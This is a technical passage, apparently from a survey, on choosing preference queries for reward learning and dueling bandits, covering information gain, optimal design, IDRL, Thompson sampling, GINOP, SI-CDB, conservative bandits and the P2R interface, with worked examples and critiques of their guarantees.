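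Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tried ensembles and dropout, and scored pairs by split votes and by information gain. Split votes in an ensemble worked best, even though votes don't reflect how confident each model is. One possible explanation is that a few networks represent the posterior too crudely for the more precise information gain formula to help. They also found that on many standard tasks, training with every reward set to the same constant, such as zero, gave about as good a policy as training with the true reward. Those tasks can't be used to compare query rules, so they used tasks where the reward made a difference.

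In the second step, even 1,000 clips of behaviour form 499,500 pairs. Shin and colleagues search random pairs of recorded clips, so they don't have to run a robot just to ask a question. Bıyık and colleagues scored a fixed pool of 500,000 random pairs in some experiments. In one of their studies, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query by volume removal, and several participants complained about the wait. Waits that long can easily use up the time saved by asking fewer questions.

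### Varied batches and when to stop

Raters often work in parallel, so developers send out many queries at once. Taking the 50 pairs with the highest individual scores can waste most of the labels, because those pairs may all address the same uncertainty.

Suppose two raters answer the 90%–10% pair independently. The first answer gives 0.53 bits on average, but the second adds only 0.21. A pair about an unrelated part of the reward would be a better second choice even if it gave only 0.3 bits. The learner should therefore build the batch one pair at a time, each time adding the pair that most increases the batch's total information. Calculating this exactly soon becomes impractical because 50 comparisons have about 10¹⁵ possible sets of answers, so batch methods approximate it.

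Even when queries are chosen one at a time, picking the best next query doesn't always lead to the best sequence. *Asking Easy Questions* included a proof that this greedy approach comes close. According to the 2020 paper, however, information gain has no such guarantee, because one answer can make a later question more valuable. For example, a question about which units a summary should use may be pointless until the learner knows that the reader is technical.

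The same problem affects a stopping rule that Bıyık and colleagues propose. They subtract a penalty, such as the time a query takes to answer, from the query's gain, and stop when no query's gain exceeds its penalty. In simulations, the rule stopped close to the best moment. Their proof that the rule is optimal compares only sequences of questions fixed in advance.

Judging each question on its own can make the learner stop too early. In a small example, half of all readers are technical, and asking whether a reader is technical gives 1 bit of information at a cost of 1.1. A technical reader always prefers one of two units, each equally likely, and other readers choose at random. Asking about units first gives 0.5 bits at a cost of 0.6. Each question loses 0.1 on its own, so a learner following the rule would stop. But if the learner first asks whether the reader is technical, and asks about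 units only if so, the second question gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 half the time. The expected total is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so asking is worthwhile.

### Tests with simulated users and people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving on a motorway, tossing an object into a basket and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. They drew 100 random reward functions for each task and simulated a rater who followed the Bradley–Terry model. On all four tasks, the learned reward weights came close to the true ones in fewer queries with information gain than with volume removal.

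The simulated raters also chose the lower-reward option less often when queries were selected by information gain, especially early on. However, they gave only slightly fewer wrong answers than with random queries.

Letting raters answer "About Equal" further reduced wrong answers. In the model Bıyık and colleagues use, raters give this answer 46% of the time when the two rewards are equal and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. The option also helped volume removal by making it less likely to pair identical choices, but learning was still faster with information gain.

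They then tested the two rules on people. Fifteen participants did the driving and tossing tasks in simulation, and 12 watched a real robot arm. Everyone answered 15 queries from each rule in a mixed order, without knowing which rule had produced which query. Participants rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks, and the difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart. After the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched the behaviour that each learned reward produced, and on average they preferred the one from information gain.

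These results are good evidence against volume removal, and Lindner and colleagues also found that it often got stuck. The results are weaker evidence that careful selection saves human effort, because no participant answered randomly chosen queries.

*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study with the same limitation, used information gain to learn which game-controller vibrations people like. Thirteen participants each compared 40 pairs in about 13 minutes and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. The learned model then predicted 92.3% of 52 further choices, but the test pairs were fairly easy, since most set the vibration it rated highest against one it rated middling or worst. Participants also tuned a favourite vibration by hand. The model ranked these favourites above about 81% of all possible settings, so it had learned participants'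 tastes only roughly. The study tried no other query rule on people.

### Optimal experimental design

Optimal experimental design is a related statistical method for choosing measurements. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let z be the vector of feature differences between the two options. Each answer then adds p(1 − p) × z zᵀ to an information matrix, where p is the chance that the first option wins. The factor p(1 − p) is the same Fisher information as before, and z zᵀ depends on which combination of features the comparison tests.

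D-optimal design chooses pairs that maximise the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. Suppose there are two features, speed and comfort, and ten comparisons that each vary one feature by one unit, with the same preference probability p throughout. If all ten vary speed, the determinant is zero because they give no information about the weight on comfort. In units of (p(1 − p))², it is 9 with nine comparisons on speed and one on comfort, and 25 with five on each. Sets of near-duplicate comparisons therefore score poorly. A related criterion, G-optimal design, minimises the uncertainty about the most uncertain reward gap.

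Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that these criteria consider how wide the range of plausible gaps is, but not where it lies. If the estimated gap is 2, give or take 1.5, the winner is already clear. If it is 0.2, give or take 0.6, the winner is still in doubt, although the range is narrower. Their aim is to predict the winner of every pair in a pool correctly. Their simpler algorithm chooses the pair with the largest value of

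margin of uncertainty − |estimated gap|

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

They prove that this can save many labels. Suppose there are d pairs, each about a separate feature, and every gap is 1 except one, which is a small number ε. A G-optimal method divides its queries almost evenly, so it needs about d/ε² labels, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

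A second, more elaborate algorithm has a bound on the number of labels it needs for any pool. Zhao and Jun prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound's main term is at most about 19 times the minimum that any equally reliable method needs if reward gaps go up to 5, and about 2,750 times that minimum if they go up to 10.

The bound also includes a preliminary round of labels, which can be very large. In the paper's synthetic test, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula requires more than six million preliminary labels to keep the chance of failure at 5%. Zhao and Jun ran the method with 75, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

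That version beat five alternatives at about 10,000 and 20,000 labels. The score was the number of pairs whose estimated gap was larger than its margin of uncertainty, not the number of winners predicted correctly, and this is close to what the algorithm is designed to optimize. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest. Forty of the pairs had small gaps and nearly all differed along the same line, so it kept choosing those and neglected the other features. The simpler algorithm was also the most accurate of six methods on a public set of chatbot preferences, where D-optimal design did well early and uncertainty sampling caught up late.

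Zhao and Jun's rule uses most of its labels on near-ties, whereas the advice from robotics is to ask easy questions, because the two have different goals. When the gap in reward is 0.1, the better option wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons to separate that rate from 50% by two standard errors. When the gap is 1, about 15 are enough. A learner that must predict every winner needs the 1,600 comparisons, but one that only has to achieve high reward can skip them, because choosing the wrong option would lower its reward by just 0.1.

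### Information about the best policy

Learning the whole reward function can take more questions than finding a good policy. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that collects food for a person but can take only four steps. It doesn't know how much the person likes each of the four foods on the map. Only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the other two foods, which takes two questions instead of four.

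Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), works like this:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each. These are the policies that might be best.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query that gives the most information about this difference.
4. Update the posterior and repeat.

A policy's expected return is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits that state. States that both policies visit equally often cancel out of the difference between their returns, as the cherry does, so the learner doesn't query their rewards. IDRL counts only the number of queries, whereas information-directed sampling, a related approach, also counts the regret from poor options.

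Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert scored single clips instead of comparing them. After 20 queries, the regret of the resulting policy was:

| How the learner chose queries | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
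| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the whole reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the queries over the entire corridor. IDRL's first queries were about the area near the start, and later ones moved along the corridor as the robot learned to travel further. With frequent updates, IDRL took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three for the other methods.

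IDRL's advantage was smaller when the expert compared trajectories. In the driving task, it was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few of them. It took about 80 hours, compared with 20 for the alternatives.

Focusing on the best policy is also a disadvantage if the task may change. If someone later opens a path to the pear, the robot will have to start asking again. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to learn someone's preferences about vibrations in general. A rule that looks only for the best vibration may find a good one sooner, but it can waste queries on vibrations that feel the same. A model of all the preferences can also suggest a substitute if a device can't produce the favourite. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing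 queries by information gain at first and switching to a search for the best option later.

### Signs that query selection is failing

Each of these methods relies on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be wrong. If every model in an ensemble has learned the same mistake, their predictions agree and the calculated gain is close to zero, so the learner never selects the comparison that would correct them. The gain can therefore fall even when the learned reward is wrong.

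Bıyık and colleagues had a similar problem when they used demonstrations to set the prior. One demonstration helped a great deal in the driving task, where 10 queries after it worked as well as 30 without it. With the robot arm, however, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one. Good demonstrations were hard to produce on that task, and the poor ones made the prior put too much probability on the wrong weights.

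Trusting raters too much has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues assume far less noise when a participant is surer of an answer. If one vibration is better by 1, a "very unsure" participant in their model chooses it 54% of the time, and a "very sure" participant chooses it almost always. A single confident mistake can then outweigh many hesitant correct answers.

The simplest check is to set aside randomly chosen pairs and compare the model's predictions with the raters' answers. Options that the model gives a 90% chance of winning should win about 90% of the time. If they win only 70% of the time, the posterior is too narrow. Random pairs also show whether selecting pairs for information has distorted the learned reward, which can happen when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

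Frequent strange queries are another warning sign. Reward models' predictions differ most on options unlike their training data, such as garbled text or a robot lying on its back, even if no sensible policy would produce them. Houlsby and colleagues saw odd choices in the first few queries, when their model had too little data, and recommend choosing those queries at random. Later in training, a developer can check whether the selected options resemble the current policy's output, or use a method like IDRL that ignores differences that don't affect the choice of policy.

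Batches of near-duplicate pairs are easy to spot by reading them. Another sign is that accuracy on the random pairs improves much less per label than it did when the learner chose one pair at a time.

Some pairs are too hard to judge. Suppose a car needs to know how fast to merge, and any speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally plausible. To cut that range in half, the car could ask whether its passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but nobody can feel that difference. Choosing pairs by information gain avoids this question only if the model of the rater includes the right amount of noise. People may also struggle for reasons that the reward gap doesn't capture, for example when two clips differ in many ways. Bıyık and colleagues try to prevent this by giving a smaller penalty to pairs that differ mainly in one feature. Frequent ties, low confidence and changed answers on repeated pairs suggest that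 the queries have become too hard.

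## Choosing pairs when poor options have a cost

A very informative query may show someone two bad answers. Dueling bandit algorithms therefore count the reward lost on both displayed options, usually as average regret. To keep regret low, a learner must choose pairs that are both good and informative.

### Why a bonus for each option fails

Ordinary bandit algorithms often use upper confidence bounds (UCB). The learner adds a bonus to each option's estimated reward, larger for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. Each try shrinks that option's bonus, so a poor option that looked promising soon stops having the highest total.

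This method can get stuck when it chooses pairs. Suppose option A has an estimated reward of 1.0 and a bonus of 0.5, while B has an estimate of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.6. A's total is 1.5 and B's is 1.4, so the pair with the highest combined total is A with itself. Comparing A with itself changes neither the estimates nor the bonuses, so the learner shows A twice in every later round, even if B is better.

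Banning pairs that show the same option twice would create a different problem, because a good learner will eventually pair the best option with itself, as Wu and Liu point out in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016). A learner that always had to show two different options would have to keep showing one that is worse than the best. If the second-best option is 0.2 worse, the regret averaged over the two options is at least 0.1 in every round.

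Separate bonuses are also a poor guide to which pairs are informative. Suppose two replies both open with a joke, and the learner doesn't know whether the user likes jokes. Both rewards are very uncertain, so both replies get a large bonus. But the effect of the jokes cancels out when the user compares the replies. A bonus for a pair should therefore measure uncertainty about the difference between the two rewards. This uncertainty is zero when an option is paired with itself.

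### Leaders, challengers and plausible winners

A learner that compares every pair of 100 options until each winner is clear must test 4,950 pairs, only 99 of which include the best option. According to *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), this naive approach leads to regret of order K² log T with K options and T rounds, while the lower bound for any algorithm is of order K log T. The log T factor arises because the learner needs more certainty before giving up on an option in a longer run.

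The Interleaved Filter, an early algorithm described in Stanford's course slides, makes one option the champion and compares it with all the others. It drops any option that the champion clearly beats and replaces the champion with any option that clearly beats it. The learner shows the last remaining champion for the rest of the run. A win is clear when the winner's share of n comparisons exceeds one half by more than √(4 ln(TK²) / n). With K = 10 options and T = 10,000 rounds, confirming that an option that wins 60% of the time is better takes about 5,500 comparisons, more than half the run.

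Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, instead choose a leader and a challenger afresh in each round. The leader is an option that looks promising on the results so far. The challenger is the option with the highest optimistic chance of beating it:

wins / n + √(α ln t / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons between the two options, t is the current round and α is a constant just above 0.5. After 1,000 rounds with α at 0.51, an option that has won 30 of 100 comparisons with the leader scores 0.49, while one that has won 4 of 10 scores 0.99 and becomes the challenger. The leader's score against itself is always 0.5, so once every rival scores less than that, the learner compares the leader with itself. The bonus rises slowly with t, so rivals are still chosen occasionally. Zoghi and colleagues prove that regret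 grows only logarithmically, and their method greatly outperformed earlier ones on data from a search application.

These algorithms keep a separate record for each pair, which is impractical when the options are responses to prompts that rarely recur. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) uses features of the options instead, so comparing one pair also gives information about others. Its algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, keeps a set of plausible winners, the options that aren't clearly worse than any other. It shows the pair from this set whose reward gap is most uncertain. As the set shrinks, the remaining options get closer to the best. Early on, though, almost every option is plausible, so both options shown can be poor.

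### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling relies on chance instead of a bonus. The learner draws one plausible set of values from its posterior, acts as if they were true, and updates the posterior with the result. An uncertain option sometimes draws a high value, so the learner tries it. Wu and Liu make two independent draws in each round:

1. Drop the options that are unlikely to beat the largest number of others, even on an optimistic reading of the results.
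2. Draw a plausible win probability for every pair. The first option is the remaining one that beats the most others in this draw.
3. Draw new probabilities of beating the first option, with its own chance fixed at 50%. Leave out any option that almost certainly beats it, because another comparison would add little. The second option is the one with the highest draw.
4. Show the pair and record the winner.

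The second draw allows the learner to pick the same option twice. Suppose A is the first option and B is its only rival. If B has won 4 of their 10 comparisons, its new draw exceeds 50% about 27% of the time, and the learner then shows both. Otherwise it shows A twice. If B has won only 2 of 10, the learner shows both about 3% of the time.

Wu and Liu use an extreme case to explain why the first step is needed. One option beats every other 50.1% of the time. A second option narrowly loses to it but always beats the rest. In most draws the second option beats more rivals, so the learner could keep choosing it for a long time. Enough comparisons between the two show that the second option can't beat everyone, and the first step then removes it. (Wu and Liu concede that the second option, the Borda winner, may be the more appropriate choice here.)

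If no two options are exactly even, the algorithm's regret is at most of order K² log T. When one option beats all the others, this improves to K log T + K² log log T. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), when several options tie for the most wins, the algorithm breaks ties at random and tends to explore all of them, so its regret grows with the number of winners. An enhanced version breaks ties by estimated regret.

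### Information-directed sampling

UCB and Thompson sampling try only options that might be the best, so they can miss a worse option that would teach them more. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe an ordinary bandit with actions numbered 1 to K, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay 0. An extra action pays 1/(2n), where n is the winning action's number. Trying the extra action once reveals the winner, but UCB and Thompson sampling never choose it because it never pays more than 0.5. Instead, they test the other actions one by one.

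Information-directed sampling instead minimises

(expected regret)² / information gain

where the gain is the expected fall in entropy about which action is best. With eight ordinary actions, trying one of them has an expected regret of 0.875 and gives 0.54 bits, a ratio of 1.41. The extra action has an expected regret of 0.83 and gives 3 bits, a ratio of 0.23, so the learner tries it first.

The same ratio deals well with duels. If the learner isn't sure that A is the best option, showing A twice has some expected regret and no information gain, so its ratio is infinite. But the learner can also choose at random between two pairs, and Russo and Van Roy prove that mixing more than two choices is never necessary. Suppose showing A twice has an expected regret of 0.05, and an informative pair has 0.45. If the learner shows the informative pair with probability q, the ratio is

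(0.05 + 0.4q)² / (q × gain)

which is lowest when q is 0.05/0.4, or one round in eight. If the expected regret of showing A twice falls to 0.01, q falls to about one round in 44. Without the square, the ratio would always be lowest at q = 1, and the learner would never stop exploring.

The ratio also gives a bound on regret. If it never exceeds Ψ, the regret of each round is at most √(Ψ × gain). The gains can't add up to more than the learner's initial entropy H, so the total regret over T rounds is at most √(Ψ × H × T).

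Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, adapt the idea to preferences. They replace the ratio with a sum, choosing the policy that maximises

expected reward + (λ/2) × information gain

where λ sets the weight on exploration. The learner draws one option from this policy and the other from a fixed baseline policy, and a rater compares them. For one-step problems with linear rewards, they prove that regret grows roughly as √T.

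The regret in that result counts only the first policy, so the result is weaker for a system whose users see both options. If the baseline's responses are 0.5 worse than the best, they add 0.25 to each round's regret, averaged over the two options, however much the learner knows.

The information term has problems too. Russo and Van Roy warn that a weighted sum like this one can reward a learner for gathering irrelevant information when it counts information about the whole environment rather than just the best action. In their example, a shop's best display always shows every product at once, but a learner using the sum may hide a customer's favourite to find out what comes second. Qi and colleagues reduce the problem by grouping nearly identical environments, but this doesn't remove large differences that are irrelevant to the decision. Their formula also includes the information in the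 rewards themselves, which the learner never sees, so it can overestimate how much a comparison will reveal.

The bound doesn't depend on the slope of the link function because Qi and colleagues assume that the posterior converges to the true environment. They acknowledge that this assumption replaces a condition on the slope. The prior would also have to fix the constant that comparisons cannot determine.

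### GINOP

GINOP, which Ben Yahmed and colleagues published in September 2026, chooses both options in a single step. It first fits a reward function r̂ to all the labels so far. It then considers every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well, and calculates the range of gaps these functions give to each pair. The width of that range, ω(x, y), is the bonus. GINOP shows the pair with the highest value of

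r̂(x) + r̂(y) + ω(x, y)

Suppose options a, b and c have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. The uncertainty about the gap is 0.1 for a and b, 1.2 for a and c, and 1.1 for b and c:

| Pair | Sum of estimates | Uncertainty at first | Score at first | Uncertainty later | Score later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| a, b | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| a, c | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
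| b, c | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

GINOP starts by comparing a and c. If the estimates stay the same while the uncertainty about c shrinks, it switches to showing a twice as soon as the uncertainty about a and c drops below 0.9, the estimated gap between them. A range of plausible gaps that includes 0.9 and is narrower than 0.9 can't include zero, so c is then certainly worse than a. In general, GINOP shows an option against itself only when it has ruled out that any other option is better.

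The regret of each round is never more than the uncertainty of the displayed pair. To see why, let x and y be the displayed options and m the best one. GINOP preferred the pair x, y to the pair m, x, so

r̂(m) + ω(m, x) ≤ r̂(y) + ω(x, y)

If the true reward function is among the plausible ones, the true gap r(m) − r(x) is at most r̂(m) − r̂(x) + ω(m, x). By the inequality above, this is at most r̂(y) − r̂(x) + ω(x, y). Exchanging x and y gives r(m) − r(y) ≤ r̂(x) − r̂(y) + ω(x, y). The estimates cancel when we average the two results, which leaves

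average regret ≤ ω(x, y)

A costly round is therefore always one in which the learner was still uncertain about the pair it showed.

### SI-CDB

SI-CDB, also from September 2026, is the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues designed to deal with saturation. It chooses the two options by different rules. The first, a, is greedy, meaning that it has the highest reward under the best-fitting reward function r₁. The second is an optimistic challenger. The learner searches all options b and all plausible reward functions r together for the highest value of

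2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a)

Apart from a term that doesn't depend on b or r, this equals

r₁(b) + 2 × [(r(b) − r(a)) − (r₁(b) − r₁(a))]

The first part is the challenger's estimated reward. The part in square brackets is how much better the challenger might do against a than the learner expects. In the example above, if the plausible gaps are spread evenly around the estimates, a scores 1.0 as its own challenger, b scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and c scores 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3. SI-CDB therefore also starts with a and c. SI-CDB always includes the option with the highest estimate, so its choice differs from GINOP's when GINOP chooses a pair without that option.

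Zhang and colleagues chose the coefficients 2, −1 and −2 to make the proof work. With these coefficients, the two options' combined regret is at most r₁'s error about the displayed gap plus twice r's error. The learner gets feedback on that gap, so it can reduce both errors, and it never needs a separate estimate for the unknown best option.

Counting the regret of both options also helps with learning. If both have rewards within 0.5 of the best option's, their rewards differ by at most 0.5, and each answer gives at least 94% as much information as a comparison between two equally good options. If only the first option's regret counted, the second could be so bad that the answer would be almost certain in advance and give little information.

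### Whether preferences cost more than rewards

Older regret bounds suggested that learning from preferences leads to far more regret than learning from rewards. Their main term includes κ, the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one option is preferred to the other. κ is very large when preferences saturate, meaning that p is close to 0 or 1 for some pairs. GINOP and SI-CDB remove κ from the main term because the options shown become similar as the learner improves. This brings p closer to 1/2, where 1/(p(1 − p)) is only 4.

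For linear rewards with d features and values between −B and B, the bounds are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Algorithm | Main term | Remaining term | Remaining term for d = 10, B = 5 (κ ≈ 22,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older linear algorithms | κd√T | none | none |
| GINOP | d√T | κd³ | 22 million |
| SI-CDB | d√(BT) | κ²d²B² | 1.2 trillion |

The main term of GINOP's bound matches the lower bound for dueling bandits with linear rewards, and it grows at the same rate as the bound for a learner that sees rewards directly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as efficient as learning from rewards. This is right about the long-run growth rate, but constant factors can still differ depending on how noisy the scores are.

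The remaining terms don't grow with T, apart from logarithms, but they matter for many rounds. The loss per round in this example is at most 10, so the total loss over T rounds is at most 10T. GINOP's bound improves on this limit only after about 2 million rounds. The older bound takes about 490 million and SI-CDB's about 120 billion, and including the hidden constants would raise all three figures. These bounds therefore don't rule out much larger losses from using preferences early in learning.

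The bounds may be too pessimistic. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than its competitors for both linear and more complex rewards. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute the older algorithms' higher regret partly to κ, which makes them explore too much because it appears in the algorithms as well as the proofs. MR-LPF, a kernel method that avoids κ by working in phases, had a regret curve similar to GINOP's.

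RCDB-S, a 2025 algorithm for linear rewards, improved the main term before GINOP and SI-CDB did. Zhang and colleagues give its main term as d × B^1.5 × √T. The main advance in 2026 was extending the results to general classes of reward functions. For these classes, two measures of complexity replace d. The first is the number of meaningfully different reward functions in the class. The second, a version of the eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest series of queries in which each answer could still surprise a learner whose model fits all the earlier answers. This dimension is about d for linear rewards, but it could be enormous for a large neural network.

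Both proofs assume that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, that the true reward function belongs to the class the learner considers, and that rewards stay within a known range. They also assume that the learner solves its optimisation problem exactly in every round. With a neural network, SI-CDB would have to refit the network and then search over options and plausible networks together. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximating this with a few gradient steps at a time, but their guarantee doesn't cover the approximation.

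### Staying above a baseline while exploring

An algorithm can have low total regret and still choose a run of terrible pairs at the start. A company that replaces a working system may want the new one to do nearly as well from the first day. In October 2026, Deb and colleagues proposed conservative dueling bandits, which must stay close to a trusted baseline throughout learning.

Conservative algorithms for ordinary bandits keep a running total of reward and compare it with the baseline's. This doesn't carry over to comparisons, which never reveal the general level of reward. Deb and colleagues show that one such algorithm, applied unchanged, can keep losing reward at a constant rate even when given the baseline's exact rewards. They instead score each option by its chance of beating the best one available, which depends only on the gap between their rewards and is at most 50%. At every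 point, the total score of the better option in each displayed pair must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total.

MaxInP-BC, the algorithm for linear rewards, proposes the most uncertain pair of plausible winners, as Maximum-Informative-Pair does. It then calculates c, an upper limit on the pair's average regret, which guarantees that the better option scores at least 0.5 − c/4. Suppose the baseline scores 0.45 and α is 0.05, so each round requires 0.4275. A pair with a c of 0.2 is guaranteed to score at least 0.45, which adds 0.0225 to the safety budget. A pair with a c of 1 is guaranteed only 0.25, which would take 0.1775 from the budget. If the budget is smaller than that, the algorithm shows the baseline instead.

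Only the better option in a pair counts towards the constraint, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe. MaxInP-BC pairs the baseline with the plausible winner it would learn most from, because showing the baseline twice would give the learner no information just when it needs more. The gap between these two options is at least half as uncertain as the gap in the rejected pair. Each such round adds 0.0225 to the budget in the example, so eight of them add enough for one pair with a c of 1.

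Deb and colleagues tested this with 50 options per round, 10,000 rounds and α at 0.05. Maximum-Informative-Pair's total score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99%, but it had 39% more regret. Always choosing the baseline led to 3.5 times as much regret as MaxInP-BC.

A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles general reward functions by choosing options at random, with lower probabilities for those with lower estimated rewards. An option whose estimated reward is g below the leader's has a probability of 1/(K + γg), where K is the number of options and γ controls how strongly the learner favours the leader. The leader gets the remaining probability. With the earlier estimates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 and γ at 10, b gets 20%, c gets 8% and a gets 72%. In a test with α at 0.02, BTIGW-BC had 2.7 times the regret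 of its unconstrained counterpart, which broke the constraint for about 190 rounds.

The guarantee doesn't cover these tests, because Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms outside the range the theory allows. In the linear test, they multiplied the margin of uncertainty by 0.05. The regret bound for MaxInP-BC also has the inverse slope in its main term, so it lacks the improvement in GINOP and SI-CDB. But the extra regret from the constraint doesn't grow with the length of the run.

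Like weak regret, the constraint ignores the worse option in each pair, which can therefore be arbitrarily bad. This gives less protection to someone who has to read both answers. The constraint also applies to the running total, so the learner may show two poor options together after a run of good ones.

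## Exploring tasks that take many steps

In a one-step task, the learner can pair any two of its options for comparison. When a task takes many steps, the learner has to find out where its actions lead as well as what people prefer, and it can only get comparisons between trajectories it has produced. For example, a robot can show someone two ways of crossing a building only after it has found them.

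Suppose a corridor has ten junctions, each with one correct turn out of two, and any wrong turn leads back to the start. A robot that turns at random gets through, on average, once in 1,024 attempts. Until it does, raters can't give it feedback on the rooms at the far end. A robot with a complete map can find those rooms, but the map doesn't show which one the raters want it to reach.

Wang and colleagues discuss two simple designs. The first runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and queries raters about every trajectory. This could require millions of queries, with training paused for each one. The second learns the whole reward function first, as developers of language models often do. Without a good existing dataset, this requires trajectories that cover everything the reward might depend on, and collecting them is at least as hard as the original learning problem.

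### The Preference-to-Reward interface

Their own design, the Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R), sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the raters. The algorithm practises as usual and requests a reward for each trajectory. P2R works like this:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the result, τ₀, as a fixed comparison trajectory. Start with the set of all reward functions under consideration.
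2. When the algorithm submits a trajectory τ, calculate how much better than τ₀ it is under each reward function in the set.
3. If these gaps agree to within a small tolerance, return one of them without asking anyone.
4. Otherwise, have raters compare τ with τ₀ m times, convert the share of wins into a gap by using the link function in reverse, and return that gap.
5. Remove the reward functions whose squared errors on the measured gaps add up to more than a set limit.

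Suppose a delivery robot's τ₀ delivered nothing and hit nothing, and all that is known about the reward is that a parcel is worth between 1 and 3. A run that delivers two parcels could be 2 to 6 better than τ₀, so P2R queries the raters. They prefer the run 88% of the time, which implies a gap of 2, or 1 per parcel. All the remaining reward functions then give a run with three parcels a gap of about 3, so P2R doesn't query the raters about it. The first run that bumps into a wall does require new queries. However many times the robot practises, it needs labels only for runs that differ in some new way.

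P2R returns the difference between a trajectory's reward and the reward of τ₀. This shifts every trajectory's reward by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same.

The theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns any algorithm that still works when each reward is wrong by up to g. Combined with P2R, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with no more interactions than it would need with true rewards. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of queries is at most

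d² / (α² g²)

where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, roughly the number of features for a linear reward, and α is the minimum slope of the link function.

This follows from the standard error of a win rate, which is at most 1/(2√m) after m comparisons. Converting the rate into a gap divides that error by the slope, which can be as small as α. Reducing the error to g therefore takes about 1/(4α²g²) comparisons. The proof uses about d times as many to keep the combined error on all the measured gaps within the limit in step 5. The other factor of d arises because about d trajectories trigger questions.

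### Whether the extra cost is small

Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences can replace rewards "with small or no extra costs". This is true for interactions, but the number of queries depends heavily on how far apart two trajectories can be. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the factor 1/α² grows as follows:

| Span of possible returns | Minimum slope α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 26 |
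| 2 | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 490 million |

Ten steps, each worth between 0 and 1, are enough to reach the last row of the table. If raters compare single steps instead, the first row applies.

Even then the bound can be large. For example, a task might have 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and a policy within 0.5 of the best return might be good enough. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for single-step comparisons are then 1.6 million practice runs and 1.7 billion queries. The bound on queries is so high because every combination of state and action may have its own reward, so d is 400. If the reward depends on only five features, that bound falls to about 260,000. P2R is therefore most useful when people's preferences are much simpler than the environment.

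Using a fixed comparison trajectory, τ₀, makes saturation worse. Suppose τ₀ is worth 0 and the learner has to determine which of two good runs, worth 9 and 10, is better. Both beat τ₀ more than 99.98% of the time, and separating the two rates by two standard errors takes about 110,000 comparisons of each run with τ₀. Comparing the two runs directly takes about 15 comparisons to meet the same standard. Recent dueling bandit algorithms avoid this problem.

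P2R also assumes that the m answers about one pair are independent. Wang and colleagues doubt that assumption in a related case, where one person ranks a list containing several copies of the same two items. A developer could ask m different people instead, but their tastes may differ.

The second algorithm, P-OMLE, makes only one query about each trajectory it compares. From all combinations of reward function and environment that fit the data, it selects the most favourable one and follows the policy that performs best under it. Its query bound grows in proportion to d, whereas P2R's grows with d³ in the same setting. But P-OMLE makes a query in every round, so the number of queries also grows with the difficulty of learning the environment. It still uses the fixed τ₀, and its bound still includes the factor 1/α².

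### Choosing the most uncertain pair of policies

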